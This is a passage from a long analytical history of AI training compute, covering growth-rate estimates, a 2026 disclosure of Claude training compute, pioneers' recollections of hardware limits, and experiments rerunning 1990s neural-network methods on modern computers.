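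Sevilla and colleagues argued for two trends mainly because a single trend did not predict what came next. Alex Lyzhov had pointed out that OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If AlphaGo Zero belongs on the main trend, growth almost stopped for two and a half years. Mixing models from the two trends could also explain why OpenAI had found a faster growth rate than they did.

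Much of this depends on the Go programs. Epoch AI lists a lower figure for AlphaGo Zero. By that figure, GPT-3 took nearly 500 times as much compute, and there was no pause. The start in 2015 also looks less sudden, because the first version of AlphaGo is listed at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a language model from December 2014 had already reached 3.0 × 10²⁰.

Epoch AI, which took over the data set, no longer divides it this way. In 2024, with three times as many estimates, it defined the frontier as the systems that were among the ten largest when they came out. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, doubling every 5 months. Training compute for all notable systems grew 4.1-fold a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), doubling every 6 months, which agrees with the 2022 result.

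Growth at the frontier slowed somewhat after 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI left two of the Go programs out of this estimate because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3-fold a year. Four of the hundreds of systems on the list (the two Go programs, AlexNet at one end and GPT-3 at the other) have therefore shaped a good part of the argument over growth rates.

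Epoch AI tentatively explained the slowdown by a "compute overhang". Until about 2018, most experiments were small compared with what existing hardware could handle, so researchers could grow them quickly by using more of it. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, experiments needed large purpose-built clusters, which made further growth harder. The machines of the 1990s fit this explanation well. If a $150,000 cluster could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in 2000, a large overhang had built up by 2010, and part of the fast growth afterwards came from researchers using computing capacity that was already available.

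### The trend up to 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. At 5-fold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The largest known training run as of mid-2026 was for xAI's language model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a billion times AlexNet's total.

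Most of this growth comes from spending. The cost of training rises about 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these produce the 5-fold increase. At 49% a year, computing power per dollar doubles every 20 months, almost the same rate at which training compute grew before 2010. Early researchers probably spent roughly constant sums on each training run and relied on better hardware for growth, whereas later ones also kept raising their budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the main source of growth since 2018 has likely been the number of chips in a training cluster, ahead of longer runs and better hardware.

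The largest training runs cannot keep growing at this rate indefinitely. Their compute grows about 5-fold a year, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's new chips would roughly double each year.

The recent estimates are also less certain than those for AlexNet, because companies stopped publishing the sizes of their networks. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which is mainly about whether laboratories could use a measure of training progress to set common limits on development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with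 OpenAI's* (2026), these models included some that set new performance records, and Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms.

Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. By Epoch AI's estimate, the first stage, pretraining on large amounts of text, used to take 90% to 99% of the total, but the later stages have since grown.

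Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP are far below the trend. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At 5-fold growth a year, training compute would reach nearly 200 times that amount by the middle of 2026, but these Claude models used less than five times as much as GPT-4.

The trend describes the largest training runs, so the disclosure does not overturn it. Anthropic said "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of training compute, pointed out in the same thread that the company's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He had assumed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one line of Claude models and considered what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that.

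If an error of that size were repeated across the industry, every estimate from the last two years of a six-year trend might be four times too high. With systems spread evenly over the period, correcting those estimates would lower the growth rate from 5-fold to about 3.7-fold a year and lengthen the doubling time from 5.2 to 6.4 months. The corrected rate is just outside Epoch AI's interval, because resampling allows for separate errors in each estimate but not for a bias that many of them share. The real correction is probably smaller, since Claude models are only some of the systems at the frontier. Even with the full correction, training compute would double more than three times as often as it did before 2010.

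The trend line for training compute is now even less useful as a guide to which models are best. OpenAI and Epoch AI both tracked training compute partly because it seemed to correlate with capability, and a model that advances the frontier with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute weakens that correlation.

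## What researchers said about the shortage of computing power

Many people who trained neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s now say their computers were far too slow. Some said so at the time but greatly underestimated how much more computing power they needed. The later statements also differ from one another, and Geoffrey Hinton's own differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Statements from the time

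Jeff Dean, who later led Google's AI research, wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with many processors. Synced's *Jeff Dean's 1990 Senior Thesis Is Better Than Yours* (2018) praised the eight-page thesis for its clear explanation of the method. The thesis covers two ways to divide the work, splitting either the examples or the network among the processors. Pomerleau and colleagues had tried both on Warp two years earlier.

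In the final report of a 1989 project, a group of students similarly argued that neural networks might show their true potential only on massively parallel machines. One of them later quoted the report in a blog post, *TBT* (2018). Their program ran 9 times faster on 10 processors, and a simulation predicted a 72-fold speedup on 96. Witbrock and Zagha began their report on the GF11 by stating that neural network simulations required "huge computational resources".

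All these researchers were working on parallel computing, so they had a reason to look for problems it could solve, but even they were thinking of only tens or hundreds of processors.

LeCun's group at AT&T sounded much less frustrated. In their 1998 paper on LeNet-5, they listed cheap machines with fast arithmetic among the reasons learning could now replace hand-designed methods. They considered training time somewhat relevant to a system's designer but of little interest to its users. The group already had a network good enough to sell and could train one within days. The speech researchers in Berkeley treated training time as a constraint, but wrote that they were surprised by how well such simple networks did.

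A 1995 bet, which Hinton described in a 2012 course lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, is further evidence of what people then thought was missing. Larry Jackel, who ran the research group that LeCun had joined, bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big neural networks worked well on large data sets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet against it, and also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Jackel lost the first bet and Vapnik lost the second, and in Hinton's account neither bet was about the speed of computers.

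### Dean's factor of a million

Dean (2022) recalled in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that in 1990 he was convinced neural networks needed more computing power, and that 64 processors instead of one would let them solve more interesting problems. He wrote that they actually needed about a million times the power of 1990 computers, which became available from about 2008.

Whether that figure is right depends on which computers and networks one compares with AlexNet.

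| Compared with AlexNet | Measure | AlexNet's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| SPARCstation 1, on the slimmer digit reader | Training speed | 1.5 million |
| Slimmer digit reader | Training compute | 2.8 million |
| Zip-code reader, 1989 | Training compute | 7 million |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | Training compute | 190,000 |
| GF11, on NETtalk, 1989 | Training speed | 260 |
| ICSI speech network, 8,000 units, 1998 | Training compute | 100 |

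Dean's figure fits an ordinary workstation of about 1990 well, which is probably what he meant. Sixty-four processors, each as fast as a SPARCstation 1 and working together perfectly, would have needed about 350 years to do AlexNet's arithmetic. But Dean's figure is thousands of times too high for the GF11, which already existed when he wrote his thesis.

Dean credited Moore's law with the increase, but that can explain only part of it. Doubling every 18 months from 1990 to 2008 gives a factor of about 4,000. The rest had to come from elsewhere, such as higher clock speeds and graphics processors, which devote much more of the chip to arithmetic.

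Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, gave a looser estimate in an interview with Web of Stories. He said that people did use the machine for neural networks but that it was thousands of times too slow, and joked that he had been off by only "a factor of a thousand, maybe a million". The first Connection Machine was about 13,000 times slower at training than AlexNet's two graphics processors, which is within his range.

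### Hinton's changing diagnosis

Hinton helped introduce backpropagation in 1986 and supervised the work on AlexNet, so people often quote him on the long delay between the two. His explanation changed considerably over the years.

In *UCL Tutorial on Deep Belief Nets*, from around 2009, Hinton listed three things wrong with backpropagation. It needed labelled data, its learning time scaled badly in networks with several hidden layers, and it could get stuck in poor local optima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve, although better settings exist elsewhere. In the abstract of a talk from about the same period, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he blamed scarce labels and difficult optimisation and didn't mention slow computers. Both talks promoted pre-training, in which a network first learns layer by layer from unlabelled data,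 and the faults he listed were largely the ones that pre-training was supposed to fix.

By the time of the 2012 lecture, Hinton put practical limits first. He said that computers had been thousands of times too slow, that labelled data sets had been hundreds of times too small, and that researchers had started deep networks with weights that were too small. A later version of the list gives larger figures. According to lecture slides by Alice Gao, in *A brief history of deep learning*, Hinton's four lessons were that data sets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, the initial weights were "stupid" and the non-linearity (the squashing function) was of the wrong type.

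The two figures for computers, "thousands" and "millions", can both be right if they refer to different dates. The 2012 lecture was mainly about why researchers gave up on backpropagation in the late 1990s. AlexNet's two graphics processors had a peak speed about 8,000 times that of the processor that trained LeNet-5, so "thousands" is reasonable for that period. "Millions" fits the workstations of the late 1980s.

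The figures for data are harder to defend. AlexNet's training set of 1.2 million images was 165 times as large as the zip-code reader's and only 20 times as large as LeNet-5's. "Hundreds" is about right for the 1989 zip-code reader, but "thousands" is too high for either network. In speech recognition, the Berkeley group already had 32 million labelled examples in 1998.

The last two items on the list, weights and non-linearity, would have cost almost nothing to fix. The backward pass multiplies the error signal by the slope of the non-linearity at every layer, and for NETtalk's S-shaped function that slope is

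$$P'(E) = P(E)\,\bigl(1 - P(E)\bigr) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Even if the weights leave the size of the error signal unchanged, five layers of logistic sigmoid units reduce it to at most $(1/4)^5$, or about a thousandth, of its original size. Small initial weights reduce it further, and the early layers then hardly learn. AlexNet's units have a slope of 1 when active, so they don't shrink the signal in this way. Training for longer on a faster computer could partly make up for a weak signal, but choosing better initial weights and a different activation function takes far less computation.

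In his Turing Award lecture (*Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*), Hinton still credited several technical advances from 2005 to 2009, including pre-training, but called the increase in computing power the "deciding factor". He also said that local optima had not been the problem, rejecting one of his own earlier explanations. In an interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), he called that explanation a myth that his own tutorial had repeated and that had survived for years because nobody checked.

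Hinton added in the Turing lecture that computing power has to be convenient to be of much use. This helps reconcile his account with the existence of machines like the GF11 and ASCI Red, which few researchers could use. In 2009, by contrast, two of Hinton's graduate students used a few graphics processors to train a speech network that did slightly better than systems developed over 30 years.

### LeCun and the loss of interest

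LeCun put less weight on computers in his recollections. He told Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the history of the field, that when he arrived at Bell Labs in October 1988, the group gave him "a big computer" and what seemed a huge data set. Within two months, his convolutional network had beaten all earlier results on that data. LeCun remembered the Sun workstation that trained the zip-code reader as ample computing power, though it was very slow by later standards.

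LeCun said that no ready-made tools for neural networks existed, so he and Léon Bottou spent about six months writing a simulator that included its own version of the programming language Lisp. He continued the work as a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton, who thought LeCun was doing nothing because he spent all his time programming.

An article in Communications of the ACM quotes LeCun as saying that training networks layer by layer works very well with very fast machines and very large data sets, which researchers had only recently obtained. According to the same article, early convolutional networks worked on small windows of perhaps 100 pixels because computers were weak. But in a joint interview with Yoshua Bengio in the same magazine, LeCun said he was surprised that the deep learning revolution came so late. He said people had abandoned neural networks from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s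 despite evidence that they worked.

Hinton gave examples of that rejection in his Turing lecture. The machine learning conference NIPS turned down one of his papers because it had already accepted another on deep learning. A reviewer for a computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues that beat the best existing results. The reviewer objected that the network had learned everything, so the paper revealed nothing about vision. Faster computers would not have changed that reviewer's mind, but they eventually produced results that the field could not dismiss.

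### How far to trust the recollections

Researchers are good witnesses to what they tried and why they stopped. In a 2012 lecture, Hinton said that he, Rumelhart and Williams came up with backpropagation in 1981, tried it on one problem and dropped it because it didn't work very well. He did not blame the computer. When he tried it again in 1985, it worked pretty well. The field therefore lost about four years because three researchers gave up early, which no published paper would show.

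The researchers' recollections are less reliable on quantities. LeCun remembered about 5,000 training examples at Bell Labs, while the 1989 paper reports 7,291. That error is harmless, but the difference between thousands and millions in Hinton's two lists matters. A well-funded laboratory might have made up a shortfall of a few thousand by buying special hardware and waiting longer, but it could not have made up a shortfall of millions.

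People may also fail to notice a shortage while living with it. Hinton told Galanos that around 40 researchers at Edinburgh in the early 1970s shared a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, supplemented by two megabytes of disk space. It seemed like all the memory anyone could want, even though his small network ran for hours. The lack of complaints from LeCun's group in 1998 is therefore weak evidence that they had enough computing power.

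Dean and Hinton infer from what worked around 2012 that a million times more compute was needed. Nobody had done training runs that large earlier, and by 2012 data sets and methods had improved as well. The best-known accounts also come from researchers who stayed with neural networks and turned out to be right. Someone who left the field in 1995 might explain its failure differently, but interviewers have had less reason to ask them.

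### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of growing computing power are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. In his account, researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method based on search or learning outperforms their program as computation gets cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

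Neural networks fit this pattern, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that convolution is itself built-in human knowledge. A person decided that the network should look for the same features everywhere in an image. Hinton made a related point in 2012 when he described convolutional networks as the exception to the failure of deep networks in the 1990s. In another case, LeCun told Mitchell, his colleague Patrice Simard trained networks to give the same answer when a digit was slightly rotated or shifted. This helped convolutional networks a little and fully connected ones, which had less built-in knowledge, a lot. Sutton could accept all this, since he allowed for convolution and expected such knowledge to help in the short run.

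A more serious problem is that Sutton's lesson gives no guidance on which general method to choose or how long to wait. The Gaussian mixtures that beat the Berkeley speech networks in 1998, like neural networks, learn from data and benefit from more computation. A laboratory that followed Sutton's advice that year could reasonably have chosen them and would have been ahead for more than a decade.

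### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. In her account, neural networks did poorly for decades because ordinary processors were bad at doing many multiplications at once, and later succeeded partly because the video game industry had paid for chips that were good at it. Other ideas may be failing now for the same reason. One of her examples is capsule networks, a design of Hinton's whose operations run poorly on current chips.

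The months LeCun spent writing software support this view, as does the gap between LeNet-5's 3% utilisation and AlexNet's 31%. The fact hardest to reconcile with this view is that suitable hardware existed much earlier. CNAPS was on sale by 1991, and graphics processors were also available well before AlexNet. Dean says that Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung used a graphics processor in 2004 to speed up a neural network almost twenty-fold.

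Hooker's argument can partly account for this. CNAPS had too little memory for a network like AlexNet, and early graphics processors were awkward to program for anything but graphics. But if any missing component can explain why an idea lost out, the argument becomes very hard to test. Hooker also understates how much researchers shape their own hardware. The Berkeley speech group designed a chip for its neural networks in the 1990s, when other methods still worked better, and Google designed its own chip after neural networks had started to outperform other methods.

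## Old methods tested on modern computers

Researchers' recollections can't settle whether more compute would have been enough for the neural networks of the 1990s, but anyone can still test this by running the old methods on a modern computer. A fair test is hard to find. AlexNet's success was on ImageNet, which dates from 2009, so no network from the 1990s has a score on it.

Computing power, data and methods may each explain part of the difference in accuracy between AlexNet and a network that a 1990s laboratory could have trained for the same task. Slow computers explain the whole difference only if a network built with the old methods would match AlexNet given the same data and training compute.

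An ideal test would enlarge LeNet-5's design to AlexNet's 724 million connections and train it on the same 1.2 million photographs, using up to 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The experimenter could crop the photographs at random, because LeCun's group was already training on distorted digits in 1998. The test would exclude dropout and rectified units, which AlexNet used in place of the older S-shaped ones, because both methods became established in deep learning only around 2010 to 2012. The old design would also need careful tuning, because a badly chosen step size can make a good network perform poorly. AlexNet's top prediction was correct for 59.3% of the ImageNet validation photographs, and any shortfall from that figure would measure what the newer methods contributed.

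No published experiment seems to do all of this. The closest experiments rerun an old network on its original task, put old parts into a network like AlexNet, or train a large network without convolution.

### Digit readers

In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 zip-code reader and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original three-day run. The original digits are probably lost, so he took digits from MNIST, shrank them to 16 × 16 pixels and drew 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. He also had to guess some details missing from the 1989 paper, such as which first-layer feature maps connect to which second-layer maps. His network misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.00% in 1989, which is close enough to suggest that he had rebuilt much the same system. The rerun is easy to repeat, and Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023)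 turns it into a set of teaching notebooks.

Karpathy then improved the network with methods from the following 33 years, without changing its size. Each of the four changes in the table is added to the ones above it. The compute column is based on the usual six operations per connection.

| Version of the zip-code reader | Training digits | Passes | Training compute (FLOP) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
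| Rerun with the 1989 methods | 7,291 | 23 | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 4.09% |
| Change 1: cross-entropy error measure | 7,291 | 23 | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 4.38% |
| Change 2: AdamW optimiser | 7,291 | 23 | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3.59% |
| Change 3: randomly shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.19% |
| Change 4: dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 80 | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with more data | 50,000 | 100 | 1.9 × 10¹² | 2.74% |
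| All four changes with more data | 50,000 | not given | | 1.25% |

The 1989 network learned to produce fixed target values, and its error was the squared distance from them. Karpathy first replaced this measure with cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the network gives to the right digit. The network then overfit, making no mistakes on its training digits but doing slightly worse on new ones. Second, he used AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight and pulls the weights gently towards zero. Third, he moved each image by up to one pixel in any direction, which gave the network more varied examples but required more passes. Dropout also needed longer training. He checked that neither extra passes alone nor rectified units alone made much difference to the original network.

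Together the four changes removed 50 of the 82 mistakes. Shifting the images removed 29 of those 50, and LeCun's group was using a similar technique by 1998, so a 1990s laboratory could have achieved more than half of the improvement. The effects of the new error measure and the optimiser are less certain, because chance alone can change a result on 2,007 digits by about ten mistakes. Karpathy also seems to have judged each change by its test error, which would make the final figure look slightly better than it is.

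The version with the 1989 methods and more data comes closest to testing the effect of compute. It was trained on seven times as many digits as the plain rerun and used 30 times as much compute, but it made more mistakes than the version with modern methods, which used only 3.5 times as much compute as the rerun. For this small network, better methods reduced errors more than extra data and compute combined. On the Sun workstation of 1989, training would have taken about ten days with the modern methods and about three months with the larger data set.

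But a network of fixed size can make only limited use of extra compute. Karpathy thought that further large gains would require a bigger network, and that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer. His network couldn't make full use of his laptop either. Training averaged about 0.7 billion FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the rate AlexNet's graphics cards had reached ten years earlier, because a tiny network that updates its weights after every digit gives a processor very little to do at once. Training was even slower on an A100, a powerful graphics processor for data centres, than on the laptop.

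Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, enlarged the network. They used plain backpropagation with S-shaped units and no convolution, and updated the weights after every digit. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights, and a program deformed all 60,000 MNIST training digits afresh before each pass. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, a record at the time, although more elaborate convolutional networks had come close with 39 and 40. They reported over 10¹⁵ weight updates, which comes to about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A later reimplementation, cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp*, gives about 800 passes for the original run, which would make the total 3.5 × 10¹⁵. Running the graphics card at top speed for all 114.5 hours of training would give 1.2 × 10¹⁶. The estimate of 6 × 10¹⁵ is 2,400 times LeNet-5's total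 but only an eightieth of AlexNet's, and the largest speech network of 1998 had used nearly as much. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Digit recognition is a favourable case for that conclusion, because a program can turn one labelled digit into many believable new ones, so the network never ran short of examples. The method was also not entirely old, since the best of these deformations dated only from 2003.

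### AlexNet with older parts

The choice of unit matters much more for photographs, which are a harder test than digits. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, changed one part at a time in CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. To save time, they used photographs of 128 × 128 pixels instead of 224 × 224 and halved the size of two of the fully connected layers. They tested three well-known designs and found that the smaller photographs lowered accuracy but didn't change which design did best. The table gives some of their results as the share of photographs for which the network's first guess was right.

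| Version of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard version, with rectified units | 47.1% |
| Tanh units | 40.1% |
| No squashing function at all | 38.9% |
| Average pooling instead of max pooling | 43.5% |
| Layers half as wide | 41.6% |
| Layers twice as wide | 53.3% |
| Layers four times as wide | 56.3% |
| 400,000 training photographs instead of 1.2 million | 39.3% |
| 200,000 training photographs | 30.5% |

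Tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, which both the 1989 zip-code reader and LeNet-5 used. In this network it lowered accuracy by 7 points and was barely better than no squashing function. (A network without one can still learn something beyond weighted sums, because max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, is itself non-linear.)

With the older logistic function, which NETtalk used, the network's error never fell from its starting value. With batch normalisation, a 2015 method that rescales the signals inside the network, the same function reached 47.5%, slightly more than rectified units reached without it. The function's S-shaped curve therefore did not by itself prevent the network from learning. The result fits the explanation that error signals fade as they pass back through the layers.

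Halving the width of the layers cuts the arithmetic to a bit less than a third and lowers accuracy by 5.5 points. The tanh network did slightly worse than the half-width network, so using tanh hurt accuracy about as much as cutting compute by a factor of four. Similarly, if a wider tanh network stayed 7 points behind an equally wide one with rectified units, it would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to reach 47.1%, which would take five times as much arithmetic.

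Krizhevsky and colleagues had found a sixfold difference in training speed by a different method. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and measured how long it took to reach 25% error on the training images. They chose the best step size for each type of unit separately and did nothing to prevent overfitting. Rectified units were always several times faster, though the size of the effect varied with the network's design. The rough agreement with Mishkin and colleagues is reassuring because they measured accuracy on new photographs after a fixed amount of training, whereas this experiment measured how fast a network fits its training images.

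A factor of four to six is tiny next to the 190,000-fold compute gap between LeNet-5 and AlexNet, but it still mattered a great deal in practice. Training AlexNet for six times as long would have taken about a month per attempt. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks if they had used the traditional units.

LeNet-5 also averaged neighbouring values where AlexNet took the maximum. In Mishkin and colleagues' network, averaging lowered accuracy by another 3.6 percentage points. On the test photographs of the 2010 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's first guess was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the best published competing method, which used hand-designed features. If the losses carry over to the full-sized network, AlexNet with tanh units would have scored about 55.5%, just above the competing method. With average pooling as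 well, it would have scored about 52%, below that method.

AlexNet's other novelties mattered less. Krizhevsky and colleagues credited 1.4 percentage points to normalizing responses across neighbouring feature maps, 0.4 to overlapping the pooling areas, and a little over 1 to randomly changing the colours of the training photographs. Without these, the old-fashioned version would have reached perhaps 49%. That would still have been respectable for a network that learned from raw pixels, but it probably would not have persuaded computer vision researchers to change their methods.

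This estimate may understate how well the old parts work. Mishkin and colleagues started every network with the same step size, which suited rectified units but may not have suited tanh. They also trained all the networks for the same number of steps, and networks that learned more slowly might have caught up with more time. Adding up the separate losses may also exaggerate their combined effect. When Mishkin and colleagues combined several improvements, the total gain was slightly smaller than the sum of the individual gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also reports, from experiments on language models, that combined improvements can yield less than their separate effects would predict.

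The estimate is too generous in other ways. Every network in these tests had dropout, random cropping and carefully scaled starting weights, all of which helped the old parts. Dropout is the biggest unknown, because Krizhevsky and colleagues reported only that AlexNet overfitted substantially without it. Mishkin and colleagues removed it only once, from a network that used a randomised form of pooling, and accuracy fell from 43.8% to 42.9%. Random pooling probably limits overfitting too, so dropout may add more than that to AlexNet's accuracy.

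Making the layers four times as wide raised accuracy by 9 points and took about 14 times as much arithmetic, but widening them to 5.7 times the original width added only another 0.2 points. A network with both tanh units and average pooling starts 10.6 points behind, so extra width alone might never have made up the difference on 1.2 million photographs. More training data helped at every size tested. Cutting the photographs from 1.2 million to 200,000 lowered accuracy by 16.6 points, more than tanh units and average pooling did together, and the labelled collections of the 1990s were even smaller.

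The value of a method can also depend on the size of the network. Rectified units made little difference to Karpathy's zip-code reader but made a 7-point difference in a network like AlexNet, which has more layers for the error signal to cross. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests the same idea on language models by comparing transformers, the design behind today's models, with LSTMs, a recurrent design from 1997. If better methods help more as networks grow, slow computers would have held back methods as well as networks, because researchers with small networks had little chance of discovering how useful these methods would become.

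### Large networks without shared weights

AlexNet's main method from the 1980s was convolution, which applies the same weights to small patches across an image. A few months before AlexNet's victory, Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google presented a network that also used small patches but had separate weights for each position. It is the best contemporary comparison for AlexNet because it was about as large and used photographs from the same collection.

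The Google network had a billion connections, 40% more than AlexNet, so the arithmetic per image was similar. But its connections did not share weights, so it also had a billion parameters, compared with AlexNet's 61 million. In its main training, the network learned to reconstruct 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos through its hidden layers, and one of its units came to respond to faces. For object recognition, the group started from a network trained this way on both YouTube and ImageNet images, added a classifier and trained the whole network further on labelled photographs.

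Both groups tested their networks on a version of ImageNet with about 9 million photographs in roughly 10,000 categories. Accuracy again counts only the network's first guess.

| System | Accuracy on 10,000 categories |
|---|---|
| Best earlier result cited by Le and colleagues | 16.7% |
| Google network, labelled photographs only | 16.1% |
| Google network, with unlabelled training first | 19.2% |
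| Best rival cited by Krizhevsky and colleagues | 21.9% |
| AlexNet with one extra convolutional layer | 32.6% |

AlexNet did not train on unlabelled data, so the fairest comparison is with the Google network that learned only from labelled photographs. AlexNet was right twice as often. The Google network did not beat the best hand-designed features on this test, but it beat them by 13.6% to 9.3% on a larger version with 22,000 categories.

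Lack of compute is an unlikely explanation, but the Google network's total is hard to pin down. Since it used each parameter once per image, a single pass through the 10 million video frames took

$$6 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{7} = 6 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is about an eighth of AlexNet's total and a reasonable lower bound. The hardware gives an upper bound. If each of the 16,000 processor cores had a peak speed of 20 billion FLOP/s, a typical figure for servers of the time, they could have done 8 × 10¹⁹ operations in three days. The true total must be far lower, because the group assigned some of the cores on each machine to reading and sending data instead of arithmetic. Epoch AI's figure of 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP corresponds to ten passes and less than 1% of the peak speed, which is plausible for a thousand machines that constantly exchange updates.

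AlexNet's total for this test is also uncertain, because the number of passes is not on record. It trained on half of the 9 million photographs, so each pass took at least 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and 20 to 90 passes would take 4 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The two networks therefore probably used amounts of compute within a factor of ten of each other, but it isn't possible to say which used more.

The comparison can't show that shared weights made the difference. The Google network also lacked rectified units, combined neighbouring values differently and was apparently trained without dropout. How long it was trained on labelled photographs is unknown, and a network with a billion parameters and 4.5 million labelled examples is very likely to overfit. Its designers were most interested in learning without labels, and they argued that separate weights let the network learn to ignore more kinds of change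 in an image than a shift in position. Still, the result is evidence against the simplest form of the compute-bottleneck thesis, because in the same year a company with far more hardware than Krizhevsky's two graphics cards trained a network of similar size and got much worse results.

*Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) also removed the small patches. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects each unit to every unit in the layer below, as NETtalk did. It has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn exactly as well if the pixels of all the photographs were scrambled in the same way. This makes it a good test of whether compute can replace the human knowledge that, as Brooks pointed out, convolution builds into a network.

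Bachmann and colleagues knew of no earlier published result for an MLP on ImageNet. They reduced the photographs to 64 × 64 pixels and trained several versions of the MLP on a single graphics card. The plain version had six layers of rectified units. The other versions expanded and then narrowed the signal inside each block, and had skip connections that carried the signal past the block unchanged. The compute figures below are calculated from the layer sizes, again counting six operations per connection.

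| Network | Photographs and passes | Training compute (FLOP) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP, unaltered photographs | 1.2 million × 100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 9.2% |
| Plain MLP, altered photographs | 1.2 million × 5,000 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 26.8% |
| MLP with skip connections | 1.2 million × 5,000 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 31.7% |
| Larger MLP with skip connections | 12 million × 800 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 43.3% |
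| AlexNet | 1.2 million × 90 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 59.3% |

With 1.5 times AlexNet's compute and the same number of photographs, the plain MLP was right less than half as often. An MLP needs little arithmetic per photograph, and this one has only about 20 million connections, so this compute was enough for 5,000 passes through the photographs. But the photographs lacked variety, and the MLP overfitted unless the program kept cropping, mirroring and blending them. These alterations helped even with ten times as many photographs. A six-block network that had trained on the larger collection scored 38.7% with them and 15.2% without.

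The best MLP was trained first on 12 million photographs in 11,000 categories, then briefly on the usual 1.2 million. At the reported speed of 450 seconds per pass, the first stage took just over four days on one GPU. Averaging the network's answers over 100 random crops of each test photograph raised its accuracy from 43.3% to 51.5%. AlexNet's 59.3% also relies on averaging, over ten crops, so 51.5% is probably the fairer number to compare with it.

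Part of the remaining difference comes from the smaller photographs. In Mishkin and colleagues' tests, going from 224 to 128 pixels lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, and the MLPs' photographs were only 64 pixels wide. In most other respects the comparison favours the MLPs. Even the plain version had layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer. Bachmann and colleagues considered it part of the minimum for reliable training. All the versions used an optimiser published in 2023 and a 2018 method of blending photographs. An MLP built strictly with the methods of the 1990s would have done worse.

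More compute would have helped. Bachmann and colleagues found that the error falls as a power of training compute, with exponents between 0.12 and 0.35 depending on the task. ImageNet was the hardest of the three tasks, so the lowest exponent probably applies to it. To bring the best MLP's error of 56.7% down to AlexNet's 40.7% would then take

$$\left(\frac{56.7}{40.7}\right)^{1/0.12} \approx 16$$

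times as much compute, or about 240 times AlexNet's total. Starting from the error after averaging over 100 crops, 48.5%, the factor is about 4, or 65 times AlexNet's total. Both are rough extrapolations, and they are optimistic because they assume that the error could keep falling towards zero.

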